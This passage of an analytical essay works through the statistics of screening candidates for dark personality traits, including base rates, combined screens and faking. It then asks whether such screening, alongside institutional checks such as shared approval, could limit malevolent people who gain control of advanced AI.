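Even where the law allows a screen, an employer needs to know how many dangerous candidates it would stop and how many harmless ones it would turn away. Researchers have not established these rates for powerful posts, so the example in this section uses illustrative figures.

### One screen

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 20 of them (2%) have extreme dark traits. The employer's screen has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. It correctly flags 12 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Only 12 of the 110 people it flags, about 11%, have extreme traits.

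The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

share of flagged people who have the trait = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

Here that is 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.098), or 0.109.

The 11% chance that someone with a flag has extreme traits is easy to confuse with the screen's sensitivity of 60%. Psychologists have long confused the two, as *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* notes, citing Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) also argued that a test should produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. This screen fails that standard because it classifies 894 people correctly, while an employer who cleared everyone would classify 980 correctly. But counting correct decisions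 treats a missed case as no worse than a false alarm, and few people would accept that when the post carries great power.

If faking halves the sensitivity, the screen catches six of the 20 and misses 14. It still flags 98 others, so only about 6% of those flagged have extreme traits. These figures assume that the employer adjusts the cutoff to keep specificity at 90%. Ordinary candidates fake too, so an unchanged cutoff would flag fewer of them. The starting sensitivity of 60% is not pessimistic, since the PCL-R cutoff had a sensitivity of only 27%, though for predicting violence rather than detecting a trait.

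### Why the base rate matters so much

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through the same problem for spies. In its example, an agency screens 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, with a test more accurate than any polygraph is likely to be in practice. If the agency sets the threshold to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees also fail. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, the great majority of those who fail the same test would be guilty. The test is equally accurate in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the base rate.

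The base rate for dark traits is uncertain. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) estimated the rate of psychopathy at 4.5% overall and 1.2% on the PCL-R. It also found a rate of 12.9% in workplace samples, compared with 1.9% in community samples. However, the workplace figure comes from only three studies with 668 people, and its confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%. In one of the three, Babiak and colleagues' study of managers, about 4% reached the PCL-R cutoff. The other two used self-report questionnaires and must have found higher rates to produce that average. None of the three selected people because they were seeking power. A base rate of 2% is therefore plausible for a strict definition of extreme traits, and 10% for a looser definition or a candidate pool where dark traits are unusually common.

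These traits vary by degree, so some of the 98 people wrongly flagged may fall just short of the definition. An employer who loosened the definition would count some of them as true cases, but the screen would be no better at finding the most dangerous people.

### Two screens

Suppose the employer adds a second, equally good screen whose errors are independent of the first's. The employer can reject only people whom both screens flag, or anyone whom either flags.

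Under the first rule, someone with extreme traits has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of rejection, and anyone else has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance. Under the second rule, someone with extreme traits passes only if both screens miss them, a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance. Anyone else has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of passing.

| Whom the employer rejects | Extreme candidates found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Share of rejected people with extreme traits |
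|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the single screen flags | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| Only people both screens flag | about 7 | 10 | 42% |
| Anyone either screen flags | about 17 | 186 | 8% |

Neither rule reduces both kinds of error. Faking also does more damage to the rule that requires both flags. If faking halves the sensitivity of both screens, rejecting only people whom both screens flag would catch about two of the 20, while rejecting anyone whom either screen flags would still catch about ten.

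The stricter standard for rejection is cheaper, though. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, point out that when a positive result requires two positive tests, nobody who passes the first needs the second. The employer would give the second screen to 110 people instead of 1,000, which matters if it is a long expert assessment. But the eight extreme candidates who passed the first screen would not take the second.

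Doctors who screen for cancer set the first test to flag nearly every real case, then use a more accurate test to clear the false alarms. The National Research Council knew of no test accurate enough to serve as the second test in screening for spies. An employer looking for dark traits has a similar problem, because slower methods, such as expert assessment, also produce serious errors.

### When both screens miss the same people

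The figures for two screens assume that the screens' errors are independent. Böttcher and colleagues note that medical researchers often assume this because it simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers rarely report how their tests' errors are related.

A charming candidate can fool both interviewers and colleagues. Suppose the first screen is an interview and the second is a set of reports from colleagues. Of the 20 extreme candidates, ten are charming. Each screen catches only 30% of those ten and 90% of the other ten, so each still has an average sensitivity of 60%.

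The interview misses eight people, seven of whom are charming. The colleagues' reports then catch only about three of those eight, instead of the five expected from a sensitivity of 60%. Together the screens find 15 of the 20 rather than 17, and nearly all of the five who get through are charming.

A medical example shows how misleading it can be to assume that errors are independent. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of ten cancers. If errors were independent, the second test should have raised sensitivity from 90% to 99%. Sensitivity stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same cancer. The repeat also produced 48 new false alarms. Ten cancers are too few to measure sensitivity precisely, but the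 two tests' results were also clearly related among the 1,299 patients without cancer.

False alarms can overlap in the same way. A blunt, anxious or unpopular candidate may do badly in an interview and also get poor reports from colleagues. If the two screens' false alarms correlated at 0.5, about 54 harmless people, rather than ten, would be flagged by both. An employer who didn't know the overlap could say only that rejecting everyone flagged by either screen would exclude between 12 and 20 of the extreme candidates.

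It therefore makes sense to combine methods that fail for different reasons. A candidate who charms one interviewer can also charm a second. Court records, and reports from former subordinates whom the candidate did not choose, depend less on how the candidate behaves in an interview.

### Formula or judgement?

Employers rarely apply rules this simple. More often, a committee looks at everything and forms an overall view. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled 25 samples from hiring and university admissions to compare this approach with formulas that combined the same information, or less. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for expert judgement. At 0.44, a candidate in the upper half of the predictions has about a 65% chance of being in the upper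 half on performance, compared with 59% at 0.28. The gap was smaller for career advancement, at 0.42 against 0.36.

Experts lose accuracy largely because they are inconsistent. They may treat past achievements as decisive for one candidate and ignore them for the next. Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which a formula derived from an expert's own past judgements predicted better than the expert did. They also suggest that a candidate's personality or demeanour may sway assessors, which would be a particular problem when the candidate is manipulative.

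A formula does not have to exclude human opinion. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, explain that people can still conduct interviews and give ratings, as long as a fixed rule combines them. Suppose assessors rate two candidates for signs of dark traits, from 1 (none) to 5 (strong):

| | Questionnaire | Interview | Former subordinates | Records | Total | Total with the last two counted double |
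|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 20 |
| Ivan | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 14 |

A committee that liked Hana might explain away the subordinates' complaints as old grudges. A fixed formula prevents this, but if it weights every method equally, it hardly separates the two candidates, because Hana's flattering questionnaire and interview offset the other evidence. Meijer and colleagues warn that adding weak information to a strong predictor can make an equally weighted total less accurate. An employer should therefore give less weight to the methods that candidates can most easily fake, and leave out any that do not predict misconduct.

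The case for formulas is weaker here than in ordinary hiring. Kuncel and colleagues studied performance, promotion, training and academic success, not rare abuses of power. Nobody has enough known cases of extreme abuse to calculate the best weights, so an employer would have to take them from research on lesser misconduct. A formula that adds up ratings could also let three mild ones offset a proven fraud in Ivan's records, so the employer would need to decide in advance which findings disqualify a candidate.

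Meijer and colleagues also describe a compromise in which a formula produces a shortlist and people choose from it. They expect this to work reasonably well because most candidates on the shortlist will be good. When screening for dark traits, though, the few dangerous people on the shortlist are likely to be the best deceivers, and the final choice gives them another chance to deceive. An employer could reduce this risk by requiring those making the choice to record their ratings before they discuss the candidates, and to explain in writing any decision to overrule the formula.

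### Filling five posts

An employer may care more about whether it appoints anyone with extreme traits than about how many such candidates pass. Suppose it fills five posts at random from those who pass. With no screen and a base rate of 2%, the chance that none of the five has extreme traits is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so the chance of appointing at least one person who does is about 10%.

After the first screen, eight of the 890 people who pass have extreme traits, and the chance falls to 4%. If faking halves the screen's sensitivity, 14 of the 896 who pass have extreme traits and the chance is 8%, so faking removes most of the benefit. The table also includes the two-screen rules, assuming independent errors and no further loss from faking, and a pool of power-seekers with a 10% base rate.

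| Screening | Chance of at least one extreme person, base rate 2% | Chance of at least one extreme person, base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 41% |
| One screen | 4% | 21% |
| One screen, with faking | 8% | 34% |
| Reject only people both screens flag | 6% | 29% |
| Reject anyone either screen flags | 2% | 10% |

Rejecting only people whom both screens flag produces few false alarms, but it leaves the employer at greater risk than using one screen alone.

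At a base rate of 10%, the single screen flags 60 of the 100 extreme candidates and 90 of the other 900, so 40% of its flags are correct. A flag is much more likely to be correct than at a base rate of 2%, but a pass is less reliable. The chance of appointing at least one extreme person after screening is 21%, about twice the chance in the 2% group with no screen. The screen would need a sensitivity of about 92% to reduce that chance to 5% without more false alarms.

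Real employers don't choose at random either. If extreme candidates were twice as likely as others to be hired, perhaps because they interview well, the chances at a 2% base rate would be about 18% without a screen and 9% with one.

### When are false alarms worth it?

The single screen rejects about eight harmless people for each extreme person it finds. That is worthwhile only if missing one extreme person does more than eight times as much harm as turning away one harmless candidate. Adding a second screen and rejecting anyone either one flags finds about five more extreme people but also rejects 88 more harmless people, or about 18 for each additional extreme person found.

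For a post with great power, even 18 may be acceptable if there are many qualified candidates. With 1,000 qualified candidates for five posts, the employer can reject 200 and still choose from 800. Most of those rejected would not have won a post anyway. If there are only ten qualified candidates and all are harmless, one screen has about a 65% chance of wrongly flagging at least one, who might have been the best of the ten.

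The National Research Council similarly distinguishes applicants from serving staff. Rejecting an applicant usually does less harm, because the organisation has not yet trained that person or come to depend on them. Turning away a nuclear physicist does more harm than turning away a baggage screener, because the employer will have more trouble filling the post and the candidate more trouble finding another job. False alarms among serving staff can do lasting damage. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, some for years, and devastated morale.

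An employer can reduce the harm to individuals by treating a flag as a reason to investigate, as the National Research Council recommends for the polygraph. In the example, about nine in ten of those investigations would concern harmless people. But investigators can clear people too readily. At the Department of Energy, follow-up inquiries almost always cleared employees who had failed a polygraph, unless they had confessed. An employer with many good candidates could instead pass over someone whose case remains doubtful, without recording the doubt as a finding of guilt. If many employers used the same screen, however, the same harmless people might be rejected repeatedly.

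A pass needs to be interpreted as cautiously as a flag. In the example, passing the screen lowers the chance that a candidate has extreme traits from 2% to 0.9%, or only to 1.6% if faking halves the screen's sensitivity. The National Research Council found that many American security officials treated a passed polygraph as clearance. It judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, would probably have passed three polygraphs in that time, even without trying to beat them.

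## Could screening work for people who would control advanced AI?

An employer who appoints a dangerous person can usually dismiss them later. That might be impossible if the person controls an extremely powerful technology, so *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) proposes screening for dark traits in people who would control such technology. It calls people "malevolent" if they are very high in at least some of the Dark Tetrad traits. The evidence reviewed here comes mainly from students, ordinary applicants and prisoners, and no study has tested a screen on the heads of AI companies or governments.

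### The case for a test that is hard to fake

Althaus and Baumann start with dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who showed signs of extreme dark traits and caused millions of deaths. They admit that this link could be misleading. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain more of the deaths than personality does. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev were also Marxist-Leninists, and they did far less harm than Stalin.

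Advanced AI could make a malevolent leader more dangerous. Someone who enjoys taking risks might ignore signs that a new system was unsafe. Someone who readily makes threats might turn a dispute between two countries with powerful AI into a catastrophe. In the worst case, a dictator could use AI to defeat every rival and use other new technology to avoid dying, so that the regime never ended. Althaus and Baumann accept that such scenarios are speculative, and they call the evidence that malevolent leaders increase broader risks, such as war, "fairly weak".

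They expect intelligent people to lie their way through ordinary questionnaires and interviews, so they want "manipulation-proof" measures. They suggest asking former associates about a candidate, checking backgrounds extensively, and scanning candidates' brains for pleasure or a lack of distress at the sight of others in pain. But they warn that a candidate may have charmed or bribed the associates, and that researchers would probably have to develop a brain test on diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from people clever enough to avoid a diagnosis.

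Althaus and Baumann argue that a test would be useful even if many people could already see what a leader was like, as with Hitler, because they may not know that others share their suspicion. A critic who calls a politician malevolent sounds like a slanderer or a partisan, and may face reprisals. If nearly everyone trusted a test, its result could give opponents a shared reason to refuse to support that politician. Althaus and Baumann compare the test's role to that of a security clearance, for which candidates already accept interviews with former spouses and reviews of their psychiatric records.

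### Optimists and sceptics

The proposal led to a long debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible. An optimistic post from April 2024 argued that employers already use many imperfect tests, that small organisations could try out new ones before political parties or leading AI companies did, and that noisy screening would probably be better than none. The history of employment testing supports the claim that employers will adopt such tests, but it also shows that a test can become popular without being reliable. American companies gave about 1.7 million polygraph tests in 1985, three years before Congress banned most private employers from using them.

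The most serious objection came from a researcher whose doctorate was on reducing impression management in personality measurement. In their experience, measures that are harder to fake are also much noisier, so the fakeable ones often predict individual behaviour better despite their bias. Getting a stronger signal might mean collecting everything a person had ever written online, without permission. The researcher also disagreed that the subject was neglected, because psychologists have worked on faking for decades.

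A supporter replied that assessors could combine several noisy measures, such as brain activity and changes in pupil size, if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each of five tests correlates at only 0.20 with a dark trait. If their errors are independent, the average of the five correlates with the trait at about 0.42. If the tests share errors, so that any two correlate at 0.30, that figure falls to about 0.30. Even at 0.42, someone in the upper half on the combined test has just a 64% chance of being in the upper half on the trait. That accuracy could be useful in research, but it is a weak basis for barring someone from office.

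An October 2024 essay on the nature and distribution of malevolence estimated that about 3% of people who had taken an online Dark Factor questionnaire gave answers that would be worrying from someone with influence over transformative AI. These people chose to take the questionnaire, so they may not be typical. The essay also cites research in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point Dark Factor scale. Such evidence about people who seek power is rare, but it comes from a six-item self-report, and most of the candidates would have much less power than the head of a leading AI company.

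*Risks from malevolent actors*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that "non-malevolence" could become a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful technologies. But 80,000 Hours lists malevolent actors as only a "sometimes recommended" problem, describes its assessment as exploratory, and knows of very little work on the subject.

### Why this differs from ordinary hiring

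A company's founder doesn't apply for the job, and if the founder also controls the shareholder vote, nobody inside the company can insist on a test. Outsiders have some influence when the founder needs something from them, such as an investment or a government contract, but an investor who fears losing the deal has little reason to ask for a test. Heads of state are similarly hard to screen. Parties could screen potential candidates, but a party that did so might lose to one that chose a ruthless and popular leader.

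The people who would control advanced AI are also capable, have good advisers and can pay for coaching. Even simple coaching improved scores on an overt integrity test. There are also so few of these people that a test would be hard to validate. If a test had flagged three of five AI executives who were later found to have extreme traits, its estimated sensitivity would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. Researchers would therefore have to estimate the test's accuracy from other groups, but a test that works on prisoners may not work on executives.

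Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who combine callousness and manipulation with good self-control. Criminal records, integrity tests and most psychopathy scales are likely to miss these people. Some may not need to lie. The October 2024 essay points out that highly narcissistic people often believe their own story, and that dark traits can exist alongside sincere moral convictions. An executive might honestly believe that only they can make AI safe and that anyone who disagrees is a danger to humanity. A lie detector would not expose this person, and a strong commitment to AI safety would not be evidence against dark traits.

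People can also change after they gain power. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge research suggesting that power corrupts, so a test result that was accurate when a leader was appointed could be falsely reassuring five years later. Repeating the test would help only if somebody could still remove the leader.

Powerful people have one disadvantage as deceivers because many others have watched them work. The head of a large company may have had hundreds of subordinates, and reports from those who have left are probably more useful than anything the executive says in an interview. But confidentiality agreements or shares in the company may keep former staff quiet.

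### What AI companies check now

AI companies vet their staff, but what they disclose mostly concerns spying and theft. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). It has also hired people from US intelligence agencies to look out for risks among its employees. In a filing with the US financial regulator, the company said it expected people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. OpenAI's head of corporate security is an FBI veteran. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

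The security teams are growing quickly. Anthropic recruited for 33 jobs in this field in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI for 22, up from nine, according to figures from the data company Revelio Labs in the Chinese business site Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). OpenAI advertised for an investigator who could search computer logs, access records and public information, and interview the people involved. Such an investigator might notice an engineer copying secret files at night, but the logs would not show a manager quietly turning colleagues against each other.

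Recent scandals have drawn attention to insider threats at AI companies. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Some staff had raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concludes that AI companies should control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. This remedy does not depend on the intruder's personality or motive.

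Even the protection against spies is incomplete. Security assessments reportedly put both OpenAI and Anthropic below the third level of a RAND security standard (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) observes that organisations still struggle to manage human insiders after decades of effort.

Vetting also seems to be weakest at the top. Huxiu reports that security advisers recommend checking people's backgrounds, finances and social lives, and even using polygraphs, but that security teams cannot veto appointments. It also reports that about 90% of companies ignore the risk that someone will compromise their executives. A security chief who reports to the chief executive is poorly placed to investigate that executive's character.

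No law, agreement or company policy reviewed here screens anyone for dark traits, though companies may use personality tests without saying so. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. These controls cover AI models rather than the people who run the companies. The European Union's AI Act regulates software that employers use to judge candidates, but it does not require AI companies to test their leaders' personalities.

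### Whoever runs the screen gains power

Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. A corrupt assessor could do this by inventing results, but a manipulative leader could also exploit an honest test. Suppose a test has a specificity of 90%. A chief executive who orders it for ten harmless critics can expect one to fail. If the executive instead sends one harmless rival to three assessors, the chance that at least one flags the rival is 27%, assuming independent errors. The executive can then publicise only the bad result. Assessors may also unknowingly favour the result their client wants, as forensic experts did in Murrie and colleagues' experiment.

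Companies already make judgements about trust that outsiders find hard to check. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Huxiu, apparently describing the same case, reports that the dismissals followed an investigation into leaks. This was not a personality screen, and neither account settles whether the company acted fairly. Such a dispute would be even harder to judge if an employer could also cite a confidential psychological score.

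Confidentiality is a problem for the proposal. One of its authors wrote on the forum that results should normally stay private and should only keep people out of very influential posts, such as senator or chief executive of a leading AI company. This would protect people with high scores from becoming outcasts, and might make powerful people less determined to block the test. However, a private result can't create the common knowledge that was supposed to stop a future dictator, so it can help only when somebody else has the authority to refuse the appointment.

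The best protection against abuse is to remove the leader's discretion over the screen. An outside body could assess everyone about to take certain posts, using criteria published in advance, and let them see and challenge the evidence. It should also screen its own members. Unless the witnesses need anonymity, a candidate can answer a finding such as "six former subordinates independently described threats" with facts, which makes it easier to contest than a high score on a psychopathy scale.

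### Where a screen might help

The table compares three groups that a screen might cover.

| | Staff with access to model weights | Directors and executives | Government overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could require it | The employer | The board, investors or a regulator | The appointing authority |
| Most useful evidence | Records and colleagues' reports | Reports from many former subordinates | Clearance files and former subordinates |
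| What to do after a flag | Give them work without access | Investigate before the appointment | Have an independent panel investigate |
| Main weakness | Young staff have short records | Founders may escape it | Politicians may misuse it |

Model weights are the numbers a system learns in training that determine how it behaves. RAND treats them as the most important thing to protect, because an attacker who obtains them can abuse the system almost without limit. An AI company can easily require its staff to be screened, and someone flagged by mistake need not lose their job. But it is simpler to give fewer people access. A dark trait test might add little to that, since it could miss a kind spy and flag a callous but loyal engineer.

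Screening seems more useful for outside appointments to boards and executive posts. These candidates do apply, or at least accept an offer, so the company can delay the appointment while it contacts people who worked for them. Screening directors is particularly important because they may have to dismiss a dangerous chief executive. But if that executive chooses both the directors and the assessor, screening may just select people who will not challenge the executive.

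Government overseers often need a security clearance, so investigators can already see much of their history. One of the proposal's authors suspects that clearances mostly detect crime, drug use and other impulsive behaviour, and so miss strategic people. The most powerful officials may not need a clearance. A Czech reader of the forum believed that the Czech president had none, even though people the president could pressure needed one.

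### Limiting what one person can do

Screening is meant to keep dangerous people out of power, while institutional checks limit the harm they can do once they have it. Althaus and Baumann suspect that many of the best political measures against malevolent leaders already exist, including democracy and the separation of powers. A company can similarly require several people to approve a critical decision.

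Suppose that 2% of possible leaders have extreme traits, and that any such leader would try to push through a disastrous plan. In one company, the leader decides alone. In another, the leader is one of five directors and needs at least two of the other four to agree. If each of those four has an independent 20% chance of agreeing, the plan passes 18% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, perhaps because the leader chose them, it passes 69% of the time. The table shows the overall chance of disaster with the single screen from the previous section, assuming that none of the other directors has extreme traits.

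| | Leader decides alone | Independent directors (20%) | Compliant directors (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 2% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Screen | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Screen, with faking | 1.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

In this example, independent directors reduce the risk more than a screen that nobody fakes, while compliant directors reduce it less. The 20% and 50% figures are invented, and real directors influence each other, so a leader who persuades one may find it easier to persuade the next. But the example shows why a company should care at least as much about who appoints its directors as about their test scores.

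Shared authority can also stop a disastrous plan from a kind but mistaken leader, which a test for dark traits would not, and it does not require anyone to judge a colleague's character. But several people take longer to decide than one, which could matter in an emergency, and they may deadlock. A determined leader can also dismantle the checks, though screening could help by keeping out some of the people most likely to try.

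One way to keep directors or overseers independent is to choose some of them by lot from a pool of qualified people. Althaus and Baumann note that people chosen at random are as likely to be malevolent as the population they come from. That may be better than a contest that favours the ruthless, and faking doesn't improve anyone's chance of being drawn.

AI could weaken these checks. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. A leader with AI systems that can do their work may need very few people. 80,000 Hours refers readers to an interview with the researcher Tom Davidson about how a tiny group could seize power this way. To restore the check, a company could require people from separate teams to approve any change to what its most capable systems will obey, and send a record of each change directly to an outside auditor.

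Checks like these also produce evidence for later screening. If a chief executive repeatedly tries to bypass the second approval or hide records from the auditor, the board can act on that behavior, which is more reliable evidence than a personality score. This works only if staff can report such attempts safely. In a later exchange under the original essay, one contributor had become less hopeful about technological solutions and more hopeful about investigative journalism and support for whistleblowers, such as paying their legal costs. These can also expose misconduct by founders and heads of state, who never had to pass a screening test to take up their positions.
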